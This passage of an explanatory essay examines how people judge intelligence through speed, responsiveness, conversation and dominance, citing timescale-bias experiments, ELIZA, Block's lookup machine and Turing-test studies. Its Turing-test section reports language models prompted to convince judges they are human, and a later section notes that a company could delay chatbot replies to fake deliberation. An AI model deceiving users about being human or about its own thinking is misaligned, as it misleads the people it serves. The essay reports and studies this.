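The next experiment therefore used things that its 63 participants had probably never seen, including laboratory robots, an animated rectangle that followed a circle, and stop-motion toys such as a plastic Godzilla. Each person watched nine films, three slow, three at roughly the pace of a human walk and three fast, and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each thing appeared. Ratings were highest at the human pace, and film speed accounted for about 15% of the variation. The fastest things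 were rated lowest, which Morewedge and colleagues suggest may have been because they looked automated. However, the fast films lasted three seconds on average, compared with 26 for the medium ones and 88 for the slow ones, so viewers had less time to notice anything clever in them.

In the third experiment, 49 students watched films of people walking along a city street at about half the average pace, at the average pace or at one and a half times it. They rated how competent, intelligent and smart each walker seemed, and whether they appeared to have a mind. Those walking at the average pace again scored highest. This held even for the first film each student saw, when they had no other walker for comparison. Here the slowest walkers scored lowest.

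In the last experiment, 94 students each watched a 35-second cartoon in which a purple blob oozed down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the human figures around it moved at its pace, at a third of that pace or at 3.3 times it, so that the blob looked relatively fast or slow in some versions. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when its pace matched that of the people. If the result holds, the bias depends on speed relative to the humans nearby, and neither the length of a film nor the difficulty of following quick movements can explain it.

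This is also the weakest of the four results. The hump accounted for only 4% of the variation in ratings, and the probability of getting so strong a pattern by chance was about 0.053 (F(1, 91) = 3.85), just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. In a pilot test, 32 other viewers rated the speeded-up humans as barely faster than the normal ones, at 4.1 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The version meant to make the blob look slow may therefore hardly have done so.

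None of the four experiments found that faster simply meant smarter. Minsky's remark about swiftness fits only the slow side of the hump, where ratings rose with speed. But the experiments measure judgements of intelligence only loosely, because the scores for the robots and the blob average intelligence with consciousness, intention and thought. Only the pedestrian study asked mainly about intelligence and competence. The experiments also varied the speed of bodily movement, not of thinking, so a robot that spent a long time choosing its next step and then took it at a walking pace would have counted as human-paced.

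### Seeing more mind, or liking someone more

Jesse Preston, who had worked on the original experiments, later co-wrote the main challenge to them. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) proposed that observers simply like people who walk at a normal pace. In a halo effect, one good impression spreads to unrelated judgements, as when readers mark an essay more generously because its writer is attractive.

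The two explanations predict different judgements of unpleasant traits such as scheming, which takes a lot of thought. If observers see more mind in someone walking at normal speed, they should find that person both cleverer and more scheming. If they merely like the person more, they should find them cleverer but less scheming.

Hernandez and colleagues showed films of slow, normal and fast walkers to 51 students in a pilot study and to 96 in the main one. In both studies, normal walkers scored higher on the good traits as a group and lower on the bad ones, as the halo explanation predicts. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for four of the sixteen traits in the main study:

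| Trait | Slow walkers | Normal walkers | Fast walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
| Helpful | 3.84 | 4.76 | 3.76 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |

Students rated fast walkers exactly as smart as people walking at a normal speed, although averages for single traits are noisy. They rated fast walkers less helpful and more scheming, which seems more like a judgement of someone in a hurry than of someone unintelligent. They rated slow walkers less smart, but no less clever.

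Liking does not explain everything either. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that a student's general feeling about a walker accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22% of the link with good ones. They showed students only people, and they note that their explanation may not extend to animals or animations.

In *Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis at Union College, Zhuzha (2011) found no timescale bias when walkers moved at normal human speeds. Zhuzha had expected participants to project their own minds onto walkers who shared their habitual pace, but the data did not support this. Participants did see more mind in walkers whom they liked and thought similar to themselves. A null result from one student project is weak evidence, but the bias may appear only at fairly unusual speeds. The slow walkers in the original films covered about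 0.7 metres a second, and people who walk that slowly on a busy street may look ill or lost.

The evidence that observers judge very slow things less intelligent is stronger than the evidence that they judge very fast people unintelligent. Fast robots may be different, since it is natural to think of a robot, but not a pedestrian, as "automated".

### Quick people and careful people

Observers who treat quickness as a sign of intelligence are partly right about humans. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a test of "inspection time", in which two vertical lines of different lengths appear briefly before a pattern covers them and wipes out the after-image. The person says which line was longer, and over many trials the experimenter works out how brief the flash can be before accuracy falls to a set level. Results correlate with IQ at about 0.4, so the two measures share roughly 16% of their variation.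 Attempts to explain this correlation by faster nerves have had mixed results. Two researchers reported a correlation of similar size between IQ and the speed of nerve signals in the arm, but a later team that included one of them failed to reproduce it.

A correlation of 0.4 makes quickness a useful but unreliable sign of intelligence. If Ann reads a briefly flashed image faster than Ben, her IQ is more likely to be higher than his, but often it is not. As *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) points out, IQ tests usually have a fixed time limit, so speed also affects the score indirectly.

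Not everyone regards quickness as a good sign. *Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts* (Jukes, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a Ugandan study in which members of a community associated intelligence with being slow, careful and active, while teachers in the same community associated it with speed. This suggests that schooling, with its timed exercises, may matter as much as nationality. Sternberg and Kaufman add that the word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, and that people in some cultures distrust work done very quickly.

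People outside the West also associate speed with intelligence, so the cultural difference is not a simple contrast between the West and everywhere else. *Task Engagement in Matrix Reasoning Performance* contrasts Western societies that emphasise processing speed with Confucian-influenced ones that associate intelligence with diligence, moral integrity and humility. But in *Global minds*, a study of how caregivers think about young children, caregivers in Guatemala, Hong Kong and Lebanon all mentioned mental quickness as a sign of intelligence. One Palestinian refugee mother in Lebanon said that an intelligent child "understands the information fast".

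These differences affect what a timed test measures. Jukes and colleagues observe that a child who faces harsh punishment or disrespect for mistakes may take longer to be sure of an answer. On a timed test, that child can score lower than an equally able one who has learned that guessing is harmless. The researchers warn against using response time as the only indicator of ability, though they do not want testers to abandon timing.

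If speed were part of the meaning of "intelligence", the Ugandan villagers who linked intelligence with slowness would be contradicting themselves, much as if they had linked bachelors with marriage. More plausibly, they disagree with the teachers about how intelligent people behave, or their own word means something slightly different from the English one.

### The case for leaving speed out

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his ability to speak and communicated through speech equipment and assistants who read his facial cues. He answered slowly and would have done badly on a conventional intelligence test. They say that we should not deny his intelligence merely because he could communicate only slowly and in limited ways. This is probably uncontroversial, but the example concerns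 slow communication rather than slow thought, so it does not settle whether a mind that thinks slowly is less intelligent.

Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019) take a more radical view in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*. They think deeply rooted assumptions have biased the study of intelligence towards taking humans as its standard, and they want a theory that explains the behaviour of any intelligent entity, whether human, machine or neither. Two imaginary agents, Faster and Slower, show what this could mean for speed. Given the same problems, both reason through the same steps to the same answers, but Faster takes a second over each step and Slower takes a century. Flaws in Slower's reasoning can't justify calling it less intelligent than Faster, because Faster's reasoning has the same flaws. The judgement seems to rest on how short human lives are compared with the time Slower needs.

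This argument is strong for problems with no deadline, such as proving a theorem. But if a rock is falling towards both agents, the same steps of reasoning save Faster and come too late for Slower. One could say that Slower is just as intelligent but less able to use its intelligence, like a brilliant person locked in a cell. One could also say, as Dennett does, that being able to act in time is part of intelligence. The example of Faster and Slower does not decide between these descriptions, because it relies on problems with no deadline.

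### Evolution as a test case

If being slow doesn't rule out intelligence, evolution has a better claim to it than Minsky allowed. In *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Watson argues from computer models that evolution can get better at evolving, in the same way that a neural network gets better at solving problems. His argument doesn't depend on how impressive wings and eyes are.

Watson gives the example of an animal that would benefit from being taller. If genetic changes affect the length of each leg separately, growing taller takes several changes, and an animal with only some of them has uneven legs and is worse off. If the genes are connected so that all the legs lengthen together, a single change helps immediately. In Watson's models, natural selection strengthens or weakens such connections in the direction that increases fitness, much as training adjusts the connections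 between artificial neurons in the direction that increases reward. Earlier evolution can therefore make later problems easier to solve.

Watson thinks the intelligent part of evolution is having acquired good building blocks, which let it solve a problem through small improvements without looking ahead. This makes evolution a learner in a fairly exact sense. But what it has learned would help with new problems only where they resemble old ones. If the animal later needed long front legs and short back ones, the connection that had helped it grow taller would get in the way.

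Evolution uses an enormous number of trials, most of which fail, and this is a better objection to calling it intelligent than the number of years it takes. Chollet's measure would count these trials as experience, and running the process faster would not reduce them. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within days, faster than many human research projects, yet people do not seem inclined to call the bacteria or the process clever. If that impression is right, slowness cannot be the only reason people do not call evolution intelligent. The waste may be part of the reason, or the fact that nobody is trying to solve the problem.

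Whether evolution is intelligent therefore depends on what one requires of intelligence. Evolution solves hard problems and, if Watson is right, it learns, but it does so with very little economy and no foresight. Someone who thinks economy is essential has a reason to exclude evolution, and that reason would still apply if evolution were fast.

### Dennett on speed, and Block's machine

Some definitions make efficient use of limited resources essential to intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition Thórisson (2020) discusses in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*. Time is one of those resources, so on this view an agent with unlimited time and knowledge would not need intelligence.

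Dennett defended the importance of speed in "Fast Thinking", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He was replying to Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man following rules by hand would take absurdly long over each reply. Searle thought the delay irrelevant, since working faster would not give the man any understanding. Dennett argued that an agent has to work out what matters in a changing world quickly enough to look after itself, and that an agent too slow to do this is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

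An agent needs only to be quick enough for its surroundings. A tortoise can be slower than a hawk, and an agent as slow as Slower might manage well in a world where nothing happened for thousands of years at a time. Dennett's argument therefore makes speed a condition for using intelligence in a particular environment, and does not support the idea that human pace is special. It need not conflict with his suggestion about human tempo, which concerns what people notice.

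A different thought experiment shows why time is not the only resource that matters. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking things up. Its programmers first list every possible typed conversation of a certain length, then keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could pass a Turing test of the chosen length, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

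With an alphabet of 30 symbols, each extra character multiplies the number of possible exchanges by 30, so the table would need 30^1000 entries, or about 10^1477, to cover every exchange of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table with one entry per atom could cover exchanges of only 54 characters. Excluding nonsense would still leave about 10^301 exchanges of 1,000 characters, if English carries about one bit of information per character, which is near the usual estimate.

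Block's machine, however, needs few steps to reply. If the entries form a tree, each typed character picks one of 30 branches, and the machine reaches its answer after at most a thousand choices. A limit on the number of steps per reply would therefore not exclude it. Its size does, because no such table could fit in the universe, let alone in a space small enough for signals to cross in the time a judge would wait.

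The reverse case is a short program that searches, which needs an impossible amount of time instead of an impossible amount of space. To find a proof of up to 1,000 characters, it writes out every string up to that length and checks whether each one is a valid proof. The program might fit on a page, and it will find a proof if one exists within that length. But it may have to check about 10^1477 strings. A computer that checked a billion billion strings a second would need up to 10^1459 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

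In "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues from cases like these that the interesting claim is that a program could pass a Turing test using a reasonable amount of time and memory. It is trivially true that some program could pass, because a suitable table exists in principle for any fixed length of conversation. Computer scientists usually judge what is reasonable by how the time and memory needed grow with the size of the problem. If a method's running time grows as the square of the conversation's length, doubling the length makes it take four times as long. Doubling the 1,000-character conversation, however, squares the number of entries in Block's table, from 10^1477 to 10^2954.

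This also answers part of Legg and Hutter's case for leaving resources out. Their example of a vastly more powerful kind of computer is a fair objection to a fixed limit in seconds or bytes, but a much weaker one to a limit on how quickly resource use grows with the size of the problem. If the searching program ran a million times faster, it could look for proofs only about four characters longer in the same time, because each extra character multiplies the search by 30, and 30^4 is 810,000.

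Block could reply that his argument doesn't require that the machine could be built. If something could conceivably converse sensibly without being intelligent, then intelligence does not consist in sensible conversation. Aaronson's point does not refute this, but it does mean that anything we meet that converses well for an hour must be doing something more economical than looking up whole conversations, which is some evidence that it can generalise. Legg and Hutter, who accept the giant table as intelligent, would presumably see no problem here. For anyone who shares Block's reaction to the table, economy is a better candidate than speed for the missing part of the definition.

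### Putting time into a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to build a test that would work for any kind of agent at any speed. They start from Legg and Hutter's framework but ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They also note that if time did not count, exhaustive search would be an acceptable method and intelligent machines would seem easier to build than they are. But they think dull agents probably could not solve many hard problems even in infinite time, which suggests that intelligence involves more than speed.

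Timing the test creates problems of its own. If the test adds up rewards over a session, a very fast agent that does slightly better than chance can beat a slow agent that does well. Averaging the rewards over the agent's actions removes that advantage, but an agent can then cheat by acting at random until it gets lucky and stopping while its average is good. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count fewer of an agent's moves the longer it stays idle afterwards. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of a one-minute session and then does nothing, its score is the average reward for its first five moves.

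They call the result an "anytime" test, because the examiner can stop it at any moment and read off a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. It works as follows:

1. The agent enters a very simple environment for a very short time, for example one microsecond.
2. The test records the agent's average reward, which lies between −1 and 1. The environments are balanced so that random behaviour earns zero in the long run.
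3. A positive reward raises the complexity of the next environment and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the reward. From complexity 4, a reward of 0.5 leads to complexity 5.
4. The time allowed grows by half, and the agent enters a new environment.
5. When the test stops, the agent's score is its average reward over all the environments so far.

The time allowed starts very small so that the examiner need not know in advance whether the agent is a person or a program that acts a million times a second. It soon grows to suit the agent's speed. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed matters a great deal in a short test and less as the test gets longer.

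Under their rules, the influence of speed fades slowly. An agent that needs one second for each action can do nothing in the first 35 environments, which together last less than three seconds, so it scores zero in all of them, and these zeros stay in its average. The table gives the score such an agent would reach if it earned a perfect reward in every later environment.

| Length of test | Environments completed | Long enough for one action | Highest possible score |
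|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 minutes | 48 | 13 | 0.27 |
| About 20 hours | 60 | 25 | 0.42 |
| About 7 weeks | 70 | 35 | 0.50 |

A program that acted within a microsecond could approach a score of 1 in each case. The slower agent would still score at most half as much as the program after seven weeks of flawless performance, even if both were equally good at finding patterns.

The examiner could avoid this by starting the test at one second instead of one microsecond, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow such changes when something is known about the agent. But they designed the test to avoid favouring any kind of agent, and a one-second start suits humans. They earlier reject a fixed interval of a few seconds between observations because it looks "quite anthropomorphic". The choice of starting time can change which agent scores higher, as can the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's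 formula.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version of the test that ignores the agent's speed by counting actions instead of seconds. They let the examiner choose which version to use. This seems reasonable, since speed matters more when choosing a pilot than when choosing a mathematician.

### Very fast and very patient AI

An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does a year of human thinking in under nine hours. Whether this makes it more intelligent depends on one's view of Faster and Slower. Speed does make the system more capable when a quick response is needed, and lets it attempt more problems in the same time. It helps much less if the system's method is poor, as the four extra characters in the proof search show.

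If the robot films are a guide, people may see very fast behaviour as automatic and conclude that there is little thought behind it. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the bias may have evolved because reading minds is useful mainly with creatures that move at about our own pace. Guessing the intentions of something too fast to catch or avoid is of little use, and a fixed rule such as "run away" works better. That reasoning does not apply to a fast AI system, whose goals may matter a great deal to people who cannot keep up with it. However, nobody in these experiments judged a mind by the speed of its thinking, so applying the results to AI is a guess.

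A system that works for days on one problem presents the opposite difficulty. Someone watching it sees no movement and no answers, much as with a plant, and may give it no credit until it finishes. Some people may then judge it less intelligent for taking so long, while the Ugandan villagers might see the delay as a sign of care. Neither reaction has much basis, because the system may have reasoned its way to the answer or tried billions of possibilities, and we can't tell which from the number of days. We also can't tell how much work it did, because a thousand copies working in parallel can do almost three years of searching in a day.

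A more informative measure is how much more computation a system needs as problems get harder. To measure this, one can give the system a series of similar problems with increasingly long solutions and record the total computation it uses on each. Blind search through a 30-symbol alphabet needs 30 times as much computation for every extra character, so it soon fails however fast the computer is. If the computation grows much less steeply than this, the system must be exploiting some structure in the problems, whether it takes a second or a week to solve each one.

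## How responsiveness and conversation create an impression of intelligence

Few users will measure how much more computation an AI system needs as problems get harder, but they can see whether it answers them, how soon, and whether the answer fits what they said. Very little responsiveness of this kind is enough for people to start treating a thing as an agent, meaning something that perceives, wants and acts.

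### Moving shapes and a furry object

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a roughly two-and-a-half-minute film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the first 34 students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at the end. All the others described living things, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story.

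Heider and Simmel then told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each was. Thirteen described the small triangle as clever, sly or something similar. Three called the large triangle stupid, although it had won a fight. Heider and Simmel trace both judgements to a scene in which the small triangle and the disc seem to lock the large one in its house. The shapes had no abilities, so students could judge their intelligence only from how they appeared to treat one another. These answers are weaker evidence than the first group's because the instructions had told students to treat the shapes as people.

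In "Whose Gaze Will Infants Follow?" (1998), the psychologists Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey tested whether one-year-olds would look where an unfamiliar furry object turned. The object had a face in some versions and none in others. For some infants it beeped and flashed in reply to their babbling and movements, while for others it beeped and flashed regardless of what they did. It then turned to one side. Infants tended to look the same way if the object had a face or had reacted to them, but not otherwise. Taking turns was enough to make them treat a faceless object as something that could look at things. Treating an object this way is much less than crediting it with intelligence, but judgements of intelligence probably start there.

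### ELIZA

A program that takes turns in words gives people far more to interpret. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described one that he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It produced each reply in a few steps:

1. It scanned the user's sentence for words on a list of keywords and picked the one with the highest rank.
2. It looked for a template, among those belonging to that keyword, that fitted the sentence. One template fitted any sentence that contained "you" and ended in "me".
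3. It cut the sentence up at those words and put a piece of it into a stock phrase. "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on", or reused something the user had typed earlier.

The reply did not depend on what the words meant. If someone had typed "It seems that you blick me", the same template would have produced "What makes you think I blick you".

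The fourth step, reusing an earlier statement, could produce the most impressive lines. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Later, after some remarks about her father, she types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. A therapist who said this would seem to have noticed a pattern in her life. The program had stored the earlier sentence because it contained the word "my", and it reused the sentence because "Bullies" was not on its list of keywords.

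Weizenbaum had his program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about the program and credited it with knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum thought that the users supplied all of these themselves, and called them "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

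Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even brief contact with a fairly simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. The tendency to credit a responsive program with more understanding than it has is now called the ELIZA effect.

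The anecdote about the secretary is weaker evidence for that conclusion than the other one. Somebody who insists that a human is typing the replies has a false belief about the program, but the secretary knew that it was a program. People may want privacy when they write a diary without thinking that the diary understands them.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of a conversation, and that neither humans nor machines can understand absolutely. By this standard, ELIZA might understand enough to keep someone talking, but far too little to advise them.

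### People who fail to pass as people

Judges in a Turing test can also mistake a human for a machine, and in two studies they did so about a third of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which each judge talked to one partner. Judges recognised the human partners as human 66% of the time. In a more controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges took humans to be human 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model GPT-4 and 22% for ELIZA.

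These people had whatever intelligence humans normally have, but judges still did not recognise them as human. The judge who thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare even counted knowledge against a person. Judges seem to compare each partner with their own idea of how a person chats, and many people do not match it.

A judge who talks to only one partner also has to guess how often partners are machines. A judge who expects most of them to be machines will reject many humans, whatever they write. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, avoided this problem by returning to Turing's original arrangement, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time.

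### The 73% result

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version of this work, describes 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played some rounds as the judge and others as the human whom the judge had to identify. The judge exchanged messages with the human and the program on a split screen for up to five minutes. The program's messages arrived after a short delay that depended on their length, presumably so that instant replies would not give it away.

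Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a later experiment, 205 new participants chatted for 15 minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports the results, which the table shows beside those of the shorter games. Judges who could not tell the program from a person would choose the program as the human 50% of the time.

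| Program | Chosen as the human after 5 minutes | Chosen as the human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic prompt | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | – |

Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is more surprising than 50% would have been. If they had seen no difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people, they would have been right about half the time. They did see a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than the actual humans did.

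With the basic prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o was chosen as the human significantly more often than ELIZA in either group of participants. Judges chose GPT-4o about as rarely as ELIZA, even though GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA could only rearrange the user's sentences.

### What the judges were assessing

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's success rate in the Turing test from 36% to 73%, but it gave the model no new ability to solve problems. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a prompt changes the agent because it changes what the system does in a given situation. But there is no reason to expect slang and shyness to increase the agent's reward across all computable environments.

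The judges' questions also had little to do with problem-solving. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some chose a partner as the human because it had made a mistake or did not know something that any AI should know, and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge tended to be among the most accurate. A judge could therefore reject a partner for seeming more knowledgeable.

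Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. This fits the question the judges answered, which was who was human, not who was intelligent. "Sociability" doesn't quite describe what they were assessing, since the winning persona was an introvert. Asking them to rate intelligence might give quite different results, and a model without the persona might well score higher.

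Still, the test has some connection to intelligence, because a program has to cope with whatever a stranger chooses to talk about for fifteen minutes, which ELIZA mostly could not do. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) argues that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent interaction takes. Passing is therefore some evidence of ability, but failing is much weaker evidence of its absence, since GPT-4.5 passed or failed depending on its instructions.

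Bergen has also suggested that the models can appear humanlike but are less good at working out what that requires. Segersven and Henttonen's experiment, carried out in Finnish in May 2026, casts some doubt on this. They described the test to a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and had it write the prompt itself. The prompt gave the aim as seeming a credible ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one, and advised against understanding everything too quickly and perfectly. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

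Judges identified the human in 17 of 36 games, mistook the model for the human in 16 and were undecided in three. Segersven and Henttonen had expected Finnish to expose the model, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Instead, colloquial language misled the judges. They cited it in 23 rounds as a reason for thinking that a reply came from a human, and were right in two of those rounds and wrong in 15.

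The model counted as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with few games. There were only 36, so the overall result is statistically compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in a larger test.

There is better evidence that judges rely on outdated signs. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed each of 3,824 people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a human and one by an AI model. They used only correct answers so that faulty reasoning could not reveal the source. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation distinguished the two sources with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

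People did worse than this. When asked to pick the human answer, they had a sensitivity score of 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5, where zero means guessing. They kept giving weight to length, which had helped them identify GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's from human ones. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 as a judge, so the text still contained enough information to do much better than most people did.

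### Quick and slow replies

A reply can seem responsive because it is relevant or because it comes quickly. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) tested the effect of speed in seven studies with 1,928 participants, reported in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In one study, 486 people imagined working as sales officers and rated the accuracy of sales forecasts that came quickly or slowly from a colleague or an algorithm. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

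| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness helped the colleague a great deal but hurt the algorithm a little. It hurt the algorithm more in a study of football predictions, in which 236 people saw either 12 quick predictions or 12 slow ones. The slow algorithm scored 0.44 points lower than the quick one on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last, so people seemed to become less patient with it over time.

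Participants in the sales study took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms, but drew different conclusions from it. About 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Effort looks like care when a task is difficult, but doesn't improve the result when the task is easy. In two further studies, Efendić and colleagues told participants that some predictions were very difficult because little information was available. For these predictions, people rated slow answers as more accurate than quick ones.

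These studies described response speeds in phrases such as "after a long pause", so participants did not experience the delays themselves. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Many participants took the longer delays for deliberation, although some long waits caused frustration or doubts about reliability.

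GPT-4o produced the replies in every group, and the software held them back until the set time had passed. Participants credited the chatbot with thinking that had not taken place. This is an ELIZA effect caused by the delay rather than the chatbot's words, and a company could produce it on purpose.

Efendić and colleagues found that delay lowered trust in an algorithm, while Tan and colleagues found that it improved people's impression of a chatbot. People may think advice and writing are harder for a machine than forecasting sales, in which case the same explanation covers both results. They may also have learned since 2020 that some chatbots take longer when they reason. The studies differ in task, date and method, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

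Many chatbots now display a "thinking" stage before they answer. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) generally took its length as a sign of effort. Those who used a chatbot designed for emotional support felt it was pausing to think about them and their needs. Those who used one designed for expert advice described a more mechanical process but expressed more trust in its suggestions.

Delay is less welcome when people want company or an easy exchange. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual agents that replied after different delays. Thirty-one people liked the agent that took 1.5 seconds most, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds most, compared with about 18 expected if delay made no difference. These preferences don't show which agent people thought was most intelligent.

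These results weaken the claim that people think a chatbot is intelligent because it replies within seconds. As with timescale bias, greater speed does not reliably make it seem more intelligent. It probably matters more that a reply fits what the user has just said, since even ELIZA could impress people by reusing their own words in its replies.

### Capable systems that hold no conversation

If people treat conversation as a sign of intelligence, they may underestimate the intelligence of systems that do not converse. *AI and its consequences for the written word* observes that a talking chatbot creates a feeling that there is someone "on the other side", which a computer printing thousands of correct decimals rarely does. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, made great progress on a problem biologists had worked on for decades, but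 its output is essentially a list of coordinates, just as a chess engine's output is a move. Many people might think a chatbot that fluently explains protein folding is more intelligent than AlphaFold.

This is plausible but largely conjecture, because the experiments on conversation and delay do not test it. Every program in Jones and Bergen's games and every version of Tan and colleagues' chatbot could hold some sort of conversation. To measure the effect, researchers could give two groups the same chess engine, include a chat window for only one group, and ask both how intelligent the engine is. If the moves were equally good, any difference in the ratings would have to come from the conversation.

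Efendić and colleagues' results count against a broad version of the claim. Participants rated a sales algorithm's forecasts as more accurate than a human colleague's, at 4.80 against 4.09 on average, although the algorithm conversed with nobody. People can evidently believe that a system is good at its job when it doesn't converse with them. But they also trust pocket calculators without calling them intelligent, so they could accept that AlphaFold is extremely accurate and still see no intelligence in it.

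Whether it would be a mistake to rank a chatbot above AlphaFold depends on the definition of intelligence. AlphaFold does well by Minsky's definition because it solves a hard problem. Legg and Hutter's formula would probably give it a very low score, as it does Deep Blue, because each can do only one thing. Someone who ranked the chatbot higher merely because it talks could therefore produce the same ranking as the formula without considering how many kinds of problem either system can solve.

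## Whether what dominates is thereby intelligent

People often take dominance as a sign of intelligence, and dominance can mean winning, giving orders or controlling what happens to others. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation, but it impressed people because it had beaten the world chess champion. Those who warn about AI tend to infer dominance from intelligence instead, and expect that a machine more intelligent than people would end up controlling them.

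### Evidence or criterion

Dominance, like speed, could be merely evidence of intelligence. A stronger claim is that intelligence consists in dominance, so that whatever dominates is more intelligent because it dominates. One clear counterexample would refute the stronger claim, but dominance could still be useful evidence even if it sometimes misleads.

Humans reason and plan better than gorillas, and they also decide how much forest the gorillas have left. This example fits both claims, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

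If dominance means outweighing or outnumbering others, using it as the criterion for intelligence ranks bacteria or ants above people. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that the world's bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a thousand times as much as all living humans. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or some 2.5 million for each person. Counting only deliberate control over others as dominance would avoid this ranking. But deliberate control takes planning and foresight, which are forms of intelligence, so the definition would be circular.

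Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who has written a book on intelligence, would accept that bacteria are intelligent, but for a different reason. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he says that it makes little sense to deny intelligence to bacteria or mushrooms, because every living thing models its environment in some way. On this view, a rare microbe would qualify as readily as the most successful one.

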